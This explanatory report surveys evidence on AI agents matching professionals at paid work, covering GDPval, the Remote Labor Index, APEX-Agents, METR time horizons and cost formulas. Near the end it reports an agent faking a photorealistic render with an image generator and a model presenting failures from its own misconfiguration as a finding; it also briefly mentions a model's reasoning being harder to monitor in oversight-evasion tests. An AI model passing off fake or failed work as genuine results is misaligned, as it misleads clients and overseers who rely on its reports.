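# AI agents approaching human level at economically valuable work: the evidence, the possible benefits and the risks

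## What does it mean for an AI agent to match humans at economic work?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or office software. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent acts, takes in the result, and acts again until it finishes or gives up. Companies now sell agents for paid work such as programming, legal drafting and design, and researchers have tried to measure how close agents come to the people who do that work. The answer depends a lot on what "close" means, because an agent can write a report that experts prefer to a professional's and still be unable to finish the project that the report belongs to.

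Drafting a tax return is an everyday example. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, can fill out a draft return from a W-2, the form US employers use to report an employee's wages. An agent doing this would open the form, read the wages and the tax withheld, open the tax software and type the figures into the right boxes. If the software required the number of dependants, which is not on the form, the agent would ask the user. It would leave the draft for the user to check and sign. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the same model, lists similar chores, such as updating customer records and organising a calendar.

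An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another. Elicitation is the effort researchers make to get a model's best performance in a test, through tools, time, budget and instructions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, looked at one test of banking, consulting and legal work whose scaffold offered 79 tools. Many of these were wrappers around ordinary Python tools, which the models probably knew better than the wrappers, and Brand and Burnham suspected that a simpler coding scaffold would have produced higher scores. A success in a test shows that the model can do the task, unless the answers leaked, but a failure may mean either that the model can't do it or that the elicitation was poor.

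Capability is also jagged, meaning a model can exceed experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. At its launch in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI listed among its tests of professional work. The two percentages aren't on the same scale, and 41.4% was the best result of any model in OpenAI's comparison. Even so, a gap this large makes skill at mathematics a poor guide to skill at office work.

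### Jobs as bundles of tasks

When capability is this uneven, the question of whether AI can do a job rarely has a clear answer, and economists usually ask about tasks instead. A task is one unit of work with a result that someone can judge, and a job is a changing bundle of tasks, responsibilities and relationships. Economists split jobs up because new technology tends to take over or speed up particular activities and leave the rest of the job in place. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) summarises several decades of research built on this idea. Economists found that workers who did mostly routine, repetitive tasks were most at risk of losing work to machines. They later distinguished this displacement from an opposite effect, in which technology creates new tasks for people. Eloundou and colleagues also inferred from this research that AI tools could rarely do nearly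 all of an occupation's work.

For the United States, the lists of tasks come from O*NET, a database that the Department of Labor sponsors. Release 31.0 has 18,838 task statements for 1,016 occupations, with ratings of how important, relevant and frequent the tasks are. Researchers use O*NET to choose tasks for tests and to combine results for single tasks into estimates for occupations and the whole economy.

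O*NET's entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks, 13 of them core. The importance scores include 92 for checking figures and postings for accuracy, 87 for banking cash and checks, and 81 for general office duties such as filing and answering the telephone. Of the clerks surveyed, 86% talk on the telephone every day and 66% are in constant contact with other people. An agent with access to the accounts could plausibly take over much of the accuracy checking, but it could not carry cash to the bank.

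Some of the clerk's tasks are also much easier to check than others. Reconciling bank records is close to being a verifiable task, one whose success somebody can check quickly and objectively, because it only requires seeing whether the balances agree. The equivalent in programming is running tests on the code. Whether a clerk handled an annoyed supplier well is a matter of judgement, and the answer may only become clear months later, when the supplier decides whether to renew. A task list may also miss part of the job. Eloundou and colleagues concede that some skills are tacit, that some tasks depend on others, and that their analysis would largely fail if occupations don't break down into tasks in the way the method assumes.

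### From a definition of AGI to exposure ratings

Paid work became a yardstick for AI partly through OpenAI's charter, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web reported the definition in April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*. The definition leaves a lot open, although it sounds measurable. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. The wording sets no limit on cost. It is also unclear whether a system that beat people at nearly all desk work but could not lift a box would qualify.

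OpenAI has since moved away from the definition, at least in its statements of principle. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not repeat the economic wording. Fried reports that a little over four months later, in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials had no score for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. Brockman did not support his claim with that test, although it is the measurement that best fits the charter.

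In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues studied the easier question of which tasks language models could affect. They called a task exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. Human raters judged that a chat window alone would do this for about 15% of tasks. Including tasks that would need extra software, some of which nobody had yet built, raised the share to 47%, or 56% when OpenAI's GPT-4 did the rating. On a middle measure, which gives half weight to the tasks needing extra software, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

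People often quote these figures as if they were shares of work that AI can do. They are not. Nobody in the study gave a model the tasks and graded what came back. The raters were Eloundou and colleagues themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and they knew language models better than they knew most of the occupations. Even the agreement between human and machine raters is weaker than it first looks. On direct exposure to a chat window, the human labels and GPT-4's labels matched for 80.8% of tasks. But each side marked only about 15% of tasks as exposed, and two raters marking tasks at random at that rate would match about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels was just 0.22. (It was 0.65 on the broadest measure, which is more reassuring.)

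Exposure also doesn't measure whether the software would replace a worker or help one. The raters had the models of early 2023 in mind, so the 15% is badly out of date as an estimate of what agents can do now. The ratings are best read as an informed guess about which work to examine, and finding out what agents can do requires tests of finished work.

### Three standards of human level

Such tests need a rule for what counts as human level, and the main ones use different rules.

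One rule is expert preference, in which people who work in an occupation compare two unlabelled pieces of work, one from an AI model and one from a professional, and choose the better one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to tasks from 44 occupations. The usual summary is the win-or-tie rate, the share of tasks on which the judges rate the AI's work as good as or better than the professional's. Parity in the strict sense means that wins equal losses, so a win-or-tie rate of 50% falls short of parity if there are any ties. For example, if the judges prefer the AI's work on 30% of tasks, call 25% a tie and prefer the professional's on the other 45%, the win-or-tie rate is 55%, but the judges prefer the professional's work 1.5 times as often as the AI's.

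Another rule is client acceptance. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test built mostly from real freelance projects, evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes and is at least as good as the paid professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but often found them inadequate, especially for design, where work can meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

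The last rule is that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans a given length of time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR updates as new models appear, centres on the 50% time horizon. This is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an agent is likely to complete half the time. An agent with a four-hour horizon has even odds on tasks that take an expert four hours. The agent may finish such a task in ten minutes, and a four-hour horizon does not mean that anyone could safely leave it alone for an afternoon. Very long horizons are hard to interpret because all the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration (METR, 2026).

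These rules can give very different results for the same agent. Suppose an agent produces marketing material, and each piece (a brochure, a price list, a short video) would take a professional four hours. Experts compare 100 of its pieces with a professional's versions. They prefer the agent's version 45 times, prefer the professional's 45 times and call 10 a tie, so the agent matches the professional by expert preference. But 20 of the agent's 45 losses involve a fault that no client would accept, such as a wrong price, so only 80% of its pieces are usable.

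Now a client commissions a launch campaign of eight linked pieces and needs all of them to be right. If faults occur independently and the agent never catches its own, the chance that all eight are usable is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%, so the agent fails on client acceptance about five times in six. An order of three pieces, which would take a professional twelve hours, comes out right 51% of the time, so the agent's 50% time horizon is about twelve hours. The same agent therefore matches professionals, falls far below them, or can handle a day and a half of work, depending on the rule used to judge it.

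The assumption that faults are independent is crude. Real agents sometimes find and fix their mistakes, which would raise the 17%. They can also carry an early mistake through all their later work, so that faults cluster and the calculation no longer holds. Still, an agent can match a professional's average quality on each piece of work and fail most long projects.

An agent can also do useful work even if it loses most comparisons with humans. For example, an agent that writes plain, correct reminder letters might lose nearly every comparison with a skilled writer, but a business that only wants its invoices paid would happily use the letters.

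### Cost and speed

An agent could also pass every test of quality and still have no economic effect because it costs too much or takes too long. According to TechRepublic, Brockman argued at the Astra launch that buyers should look at price per task instead of price per unit of text, since an expensive model that gets a job right on the first try can cost less than a cheap one that needs dozens of retries and human corrections.

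The price per task has to include the time people spend checking the agent's work and redoing the tasks it fails. Suppose running the agent costs C, checking its work costs R, having a person do the task costs H, and a share p of attempts pass the check. Someone who tries the agent once, and has a person do the task if the attempt fails, pays C + R + (1 − p) × H on average. Patwardhan and colleagues analyse set-ups of this kind. Trying the agent saves money when C + R < p × H.

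Suppose a task takes a professional four hours, and running an agent on it costs as much as six minutes of the professional's time. If checking the result takes half an hour, the agent is worth trying once it succeeds more than 15% of the time. If checking takes two hours, it has to succeed more than 52.5% of the time. An agent well below human-level quality can therefore pay for itself when its work is quick to check, which is one reason verifiable tasks are natural early candidates for automation. Even a better agent can lose money if checking is slow. This calculation assumes that the checker catches every serious fault, and a missed one could easily do more damage than the saved time is worth.

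AI agents have become faster as well as better, at least on tests of computer use. OpenAI reported that in simulations on one such test, OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

An AI agent could do separate tasks cheaply, quickly and well without replacing the people who hold the jobs. Brand and Burnham expect that even agents with top scores on the current tests would mostly change how professionals spend the day, with less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. They compare this with how coding agents have already changed programming.

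### From capability to benefits and risks

The case for expecting very large effects is that if agents can do a growing share of paid tasks well enough, at a falling price, skilled work that is now scarce will become plentiful, and people can put far more of it into research, medicine and ordinary production. Altman expects this to lead to new science and better lives for everyone, though he has an interest in that forecast as the head of a company that sells the technology. But success on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messy jobs, and extra output may be held up by steps that agents can't speed up, such as a clinical trial that has to follow patients for years.

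The risks come from the same capability. An agent that does a worker's tasks cheaply can raise the worker's income or eliminate their job, and Altman writes that governments may need new economic models so that everyone shares in the gains. He also warns of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. In computer security, the useful and harmful skills are almost the same, because defenders and attackers both need to find unknown flaws, whether to patch or exploit them. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level of its cybersecurity scale, and Fried reported that the company had slowed the release to add safety testing. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade oversight.

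## How good are agents at self-contained professional tasks?

On self-contained office tasks with clear instructions, the best AI agents overtook professionals some time between the autumn of 2025 and early 2026, in the opinion of experts who compared unlabelled work from both. The main evidence is GDPval, OpenAI's test of whose work experts prefer. But its tasks leave out much of what makes office work hard, and agents scored far lower on a test with messier files and stricter marking.

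### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, finance, healthcare and government. In each sector they picked up to five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label every O*NET task in an occupation as digital or not. They then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and counted an occupation as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The occupations include software developers, lawyers, pharmacists, social workers, concierges and registered nurses, although GDPval covers only the part of a nurse's work that produces a computer file.

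Professionals from these occupations wrote the tasks. They had 14 years' experience on average, and fewer than 10% of applicants were selected. They based each task on work from their own careers and supplied a request, any files it needed and a finished deliverable. Reviewers then checked each task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the paper's scores come from these. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, though half of the published ones take five hours or less.

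One task, published in full on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is for an audio technician with a touring band. The technician must draw a one-page stage plan that venues can use before the band arrives. Two singers wear in-ear monitors but also want to hear themselves from the floor speakers in front of them. The drummer sings too, has no in-ear monitor, and needs a speaker at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box. The plan must show the front of the stage at the bottom of the page, use icons for the equipment, list inputs and outputs side by side at the top, and number the speakers counterclockwise from stage right.

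An agent would work out the two lists, write code to draw the page, export a PDF and, if it is careful, check the result. Anyone can spot a missing accordion input, but it takes professional judgement to tell whether a sound engineer could read the page at a glance during a rushed setup, so OpenAI used graders from the same occupation.

Graders compared the unlabelled deliverables in pairs and gave written reasons, which took over an hour per comparison on average. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading was not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits. For example, xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Averaging over so many comparisons removes much of the noise from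 these disagreements, but with only 220 tasks, a gap of two or three points between models means little.

### The scores since 2025

GPT-4o did badly, with a win-or-tie rate of 13.7% according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* and 12.5% in the paper's cost analysis. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the test came out in September 2025, won or tied 38.8% of the time, according to CoinGeek. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1 from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, reached 47.6%, so the professionals were still slightly ahead.

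Five months later the professionals were clearly behind. Brand and Burnham list a win-or-tie rate of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026. The model won 60% of comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so it passed parity even without counting ties. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two later launch posts, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) in July and the one for GPT-6 Astra in September, gave no new win-or-tie rate.

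Scores this high are hard to improve. Brand and Burnham point out that some tasks may leave little room to do better than the professional did. Graders also disagree often enough that they would sometimes mark down even a perfect agent.

OpenAI had other experts review GPT-5's deliverables from the tasks it had lost to professionals. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They judged 23% to be better than the professional's version, and the remainder, nearly half, to be usable but weaker. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of all its deliverables were bad or catastrophic, and a little under 2% were catastrophic. The win rate could rise without such failures becoming rarer.

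In the 2025 results, win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

### The GDPval-AA ranking

Results for newer models come mostly from GDPval-AA, a version of the test that the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs. Each model does tasks from OpenAI's public set using a command line and a web browser. An AI judge compares the models' outputs in pairs (in February 2026 the judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham). Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, the system best known from chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other, and on the usual scale a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one.

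Claude Opus 5.5 leads the current ranking with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the three are effectively tied. Even if a ten-point gap were real, the higher-rated model would be expected to win only 51% of the time.

None of these ratings involves a person. The comparisons don't include the professionals' deliverables, and an Elo rating depends only on how the models do against each other. Adding 500 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any of the predicted win rates. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, and Artificial Analysis (2026) described an earlier re-anchoring in September. The published ranking would be the same whether professionals would have scored 1500 and lost to the top models about nine times in ten, or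 scored 2100 and beaten them about four times in five.

Taken together, the two tests suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its generation, would probably do at least as well against professionals as GPT-5.5 did, but one test used human judges and the other an AI judge. OpenAI's July table put Sol 254 Elo points above GPT-5.5, so Sol should win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, which rarely lost to professionals. OpenAI's own automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement between humans. However, Patwardhan and colleagues found it less reliable on strong OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output.

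The ranking probably also reflects how long each model keeps working. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra beat Sol on every professional test that OpenAI listed when it launched Astra. Astra used 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for two Claude models. If other models use their extra turns to check and polish their work, instructing Astra to do the same might narrow the gap.

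### How much time is left after checking

The cost rule from the previous section has an equivalent for time, which Patwardhan and colleagues use to estimate how much a professional saves by trying the model once:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − success rate) × human time

Suppose a task takes a professional seven hours, the model takes 0.1 hours, review takes 1.5 hours, and the professional redoes the task if the model fails. At a success rate of 40%, the expected time is 0.1 + 1.5 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.8 hours, a saving of about 17%. At 74%, it is 0.1 + 1.5 + 0.26 × 7 = 3.4 hours, roughly half the original time. Even with a model that never failed, the task would take 1.6 hours, nearly all of it review.

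In the paper, a professional takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task, at an average cost of $361. Reviewing a model's attempt takes an average of 109 minutes and costs $86. The table gives the resulting speed relative to that of an unaided professional, and a figure below 1 means the model slows the professional down.

| Model | Success rate | Model alone, no checking | Try once, then redo by hand | Keep trying until it passes |
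|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper if someone accepted everything it produced without checking, but only 1.18 times cheaper with one attempt and a review, or 1.63 times cheaper with repeated attempts.

Newer models should do better. With GPT-5.5's 84.9%, GPT-5's running time and the same review time, the formula gives a speed-up of about 2.3 times. A perfect model would reach about 3.6 times. Faster review would now help more than better first drafts.

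These figures are calculated from averages, and Patwardhan and colleagues did not time professionals working this way. The "keep trying" column is the least reliable because it uses one average success rate for all tasks. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average would still be 39%, but a person who kept retrying the tasks in the second half would never finish them. But a real user would change the instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing, so the formula may underestimate the model in other cases.

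The result also depends heavily on the quality required. Under the formula, the professional redoes every deliverable that loses to a professional's, but many of GPT-5's losing deliverables were usable. If the professional redid only the 18% or so that were unfit for use, the same averages would give a speed-up of about 2.2 times instead of 1.12. The review time is also uncertain, because it comes from graders who had a professional's version to compare against. Without that version, a reviewer in an office would have less to read but would find it harder to check the work.

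### Cluttered files and stricter marking

GDPval gives the agent little beyond the files it needs, whereas in APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, the agent first has to find the right files. The 480 tasks in APEX-Agents come from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and take an expert about two hours on average. As Brand and Burnham describe it, the agent works in a simulated workplace with duplicate files, half-finished projects and material about other clients. In one task, it has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The folders contain details of the breach and articles about the GDPR, along with files on an unrelated client and on other countries' privacy laws. About 90% of the tasks call for a written answer, which an AI judge checks against a list of facts.

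The best APEX-Agents score in February 2026 was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6, when the best GDPval score was 74%. Some of the gap may well come from the clutter, but the tests also differ in how they grade. A GDPval agent only has to match a professional, who may also have missed something, while an APEX-Agents agent has to meet a fixed standard. Mercor also used language models to make its tasks harder, and it is unclear how typical of real work they still are. The awkward 79-tool scaffold probably lowered scores too. So the 30% does not mean that agents were 30% as good as bankers, or that professionals would have scored 100%.

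The figure is also old, and Anthropic alone has since released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Scores on later tests in the same fields vary widely. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 88.5% for GPT-5.5 on its internal investment-banking modelling tasks. In July the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.2% on OpenAI's internal management-consulting tasks, the best score of any model listed. Neither launch post explains the marking well enough to show whether consulting is harder for agents or OpenAI set a harder test.

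Strict marking alone can lower scores a lot, because occasional faults add up, as they did in the eight-piece launch campaign. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts. Requiring work to meet every criterion is too harsh for a slide deck that a colleague will edit anyway, but may be about right for a merger contract.

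### Do the scores carry over to real work?

Appearance affects GDPval results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, but between 45% and 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Graders may have been rewarding polish, although Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks also come from different occupations. There is more direct evidence from GPT-5, whose win rate rose by five percentage points when OpenAI told it to check its work thoroughly, mainly for formatting. Before this, more than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares. Visible defects therefore lower the win rate, but five points is small next to the 46 that separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. Clients care about presentation too, but Brand and Burnham worry that nobody outside OpenAI knows what it did to make graders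 think like paying customers instead of judging by looks.

The test also goes out of date, because over half of the tasks involve research on the live web. Brand and Burnham found two public tasks with broken links, and about 5% that are set on a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write once the half-year is over. These outdated tasks can't explain much of the improvement, since turning all of them from losses into wins would add only about five points. It is harder to say how much models have gained from the public release of the 220 tasks, which developers can practise on. Artificial Analysis keeps the data for some of its other tests private to make such gaming harder.

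OpenAI designed the test, hired the graders and publishes the scores, and it also sells some of the models being tested. A competitor's model came top in the first results, so they don't look like crude favouritism, but the test conditions differed. OpenAI ran its own models with a code interpreter and extra software installed, and ran competitors' models through their ordinary apps, which it considered the best way to get good results from them. By April 2026 OpenAI's models held the top four places in its own table, while none of them appears among the first 15 entries in the current GDPval-AA ranking. The two rankings cover different models and use different judges, so this doesn't demonstrate bias, but it is a good reason to ignore small gaps between companies in OpenAI's figures.

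None of these problems seems large enough to undo the main result, that experts now usually prefer the best models' work on this kind of task. It is harder to say how much paid work is of this kind. Professionals rated the published tasks 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented their occupation, and graders considered 89% of them well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear as they would be at work. But the tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, and the test excludes work that relies on a company's own software, communication between people or extensive tacit knowledge.

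The agent also gets a single set of instructions, can't ask questions and never receives feedback. In the stage-plan task, for example, the request states where the drummer wants the speaker. A technician on tour would have to ask the drummer, and might get a different answer after the first show. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested shorter instructions, cut to 42% of their original length on average by removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A newer model might cope better, particularly if it could ask questions.

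## Can agents complete whole projects to a paying client's standard?

AI agents still fail most whole projects, even though experts now prefer their work on many single tasks. The most direct evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built mostly from real freelance projects. By mid-2026 the best agent completed 15.8% of the projects at least as well as the professional who originally did the work, up from 2.5% when the Index came out in October 2025. On other tests of demanding work, top scores range from about 19% to 82%. Much of that spread comes from how the designers chose tasks and defined success.

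### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety or the data company Scale AI, wanted projects that people had already finished. Through Upwork, an online marketplace, they hired 358 freelancers who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, the team had 240 projects. Each includes a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered.

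The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. In total, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000. They are longer and more varied than GDPval's tasks, and include 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio production and game development as well as data analysis and web apps.

One brief asks a freelancer to redesign a client's engagement ring, replacing its rectangular stone with a marquise-cut one, which is pointed at both ends. The freelancer gets a photo and a table of specifications, and has to deliver an updated 3D model and photorealistic images in rose gold and yellow gold. An agent would have to model the band, reshape the prongs that hold the stone and check that the images match the model. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety said the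 ring by Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but still unprofessional because its prongs were crude and rounded.

Unlike the graders in GDPval, the judges who decide whether a client would accept the agent's version know which version is the professional's, so any prejudice against AI work could lower the scores. Their verdicts agree more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful judging because almost every deliverable failed in the first round. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time.

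Human level on this scale is also below 100%, because a second freelancer working from the same brief wouldn't always match the first. If the two were equally skilled, each would match or beat the other at least half the time, so human level is between 50% and 100%. The freelancers also chose which past work to sell and probably picked projects that had gone well, so their work may be harder to match than usual. Even so, 15.8% is far below any plausible figure for a competent professional.

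The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that takes time to judge (such as improving a website's search ranking) and projects that require contact with people. These omissions probably make the Index easier for agents than freelancing. But the researchers also left out back-end programming, which builds the parts of a website that visitors don't see, because judges couldn't easily assess it in a browser. Agents are good at programming, so including it would probably have raised their scores.

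### The rise from 2.5% to 15.8%

Claude Opus 4.6 held the record, having completed 4.17% of projects (10 of 240), when the Center for AI Safety tested three newer models. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Fable 5 completed 15.8% (38 of 240).

The percentages are imprecise because there were so few successes. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 21%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only five successful projects, which could easily be luck. The 18-project difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is probably real. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best current agents may do better than 15.8%.

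Part of the rise probably comes from better elicitation. The Center ran the three new models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding scaffolds, and added a tool that let them see the screen, click and type. The agents had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics processor for jobs such as rendering, and up to 24 hours per project. They could spend $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text.

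The Center found a reviewing agent especially useful. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so a second agent opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the deliverable against the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the reviewer approves it or the budget runs out.

The Center reported that this improves results but didn't say by how much, and it didn't give any model's score under both the old and new setups. Opus 4.8 scored twice as high as Opus 4.6. If the new setup caused all of that doubling and helped Fable 5 in the same proportion, Fable 5 would have scored about 8% under the old setup, still nearly twice the previous record. So better models very likely account for a good part of the rise. Fable 5's larger budget makes the comparison a little less exact, although the Center raised it because of the model's higher price. Gains from the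 setup are as useful to a client as gains from the model, since anyone can give an agent better software and a reviewer.

### Work that only looks finished

According to Scale AI, agents at launch succeeded mostly at making sounds and images from scratch, such as sound effects and logos, and at a few data and writing projects. They failed at complex editing and at briefs with many precise steps. A project's length did not reliably predict whether an agent could do it.

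Newer agents do better on the harder briefs, but their work doesn't necessarily meet a client's standard. The Center found that they produced smoother animation for a tree-care company's one-minute advertisement and matched it better to the voiceover. For a bathroom redesign, their floor plans were more accurate and their 3D models more detailed. Fable 5 was the strongest of the three models on the bathroom project, but the Center judged that no client would accept its ring, advertisement or bathroom design as finished work.

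For the bathroom project, the client supplied a scanned property plan, photos and measurements, and wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders. A render is a picture that software computes from a 3D model, so it shows how the design would look. GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Instead of rendering it, the agent faked a render by using an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. A client who looked only at the picture might approve it and discover much later that it didn't match the design.

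This sort of fault is hard for an AI judge to catch, as the Center found when it tried to replace its human judges. It built an agent that inspected both deliverables in the relevant applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center set the agent's pass mark so that its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%, then used the same mark on two models outside that group. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

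The automated judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and people accepted 15, so people rejected at least 28 of the 43. According to the Center, this happens because checking a project takes the same skills as doing it. A judge that can't reliably operate 3D software won't open the 3D model and find out that the render is fake. The reviewing agent that helped the AI models improve their work presumably has the same limitation.

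The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. It could be useful for tracking which models are better, but its scores were too high. Scores from other tests that rely on AI judges may also be too high, especially when a new model produces more polished work than the models used to calibrate the judge.

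### Would the client save money?

An agent that completes one project in six could still be a bargain if attempts are cheap. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of the possible savings, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if the buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each one:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs) ÷ (sum of the professionals' prices)

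The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a client has six projects that a freelancer would do for $600 each, and an agent costs $100 per attempt and succeeds on one of the six projects. The $600 price is close to the Index's average, and the success rate is close to Fable 5's. Autoflation is then 1 − (100 + 5 × 600) ÷ 3,600, or about 14%. But a client who doesn't know in advance which project will succeed has to pay for all six attempts and then pay freelancers to do the other five projects. That comes to $3,600, the same as hiring freelancers for everything, and the client also has to check the agent's six deliverables.

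By the same cost rule as for single tasks, trying the agent first on every project saves money only if an attempt and its review together cost less than about $100. Fable 5 may well have spent less than its $150 limit on many projects, since the Center set limits that would rarely stop an agent early. A client could also do much better by giving agents only the kinds of work they do well, though this takes some experience of where they fail.

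### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Freelance projects come with a fixed brief, but an employee also has to work out what a colleague needs and how the organisation likes things done. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI models could do this on work from its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received about the same context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt per task and no human help.

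Epoch scored the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to infer an unwritten standard from examples. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model included so much information that the point was hard to see, whereas Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart.

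A failed pilot experiment shows most clearly why 65% is still a fail. In the pilot, a small trial before a larger study, GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models. It set the limit on how much text each model could produce too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have noticed the missing answers, raised the limit and run the trial again.

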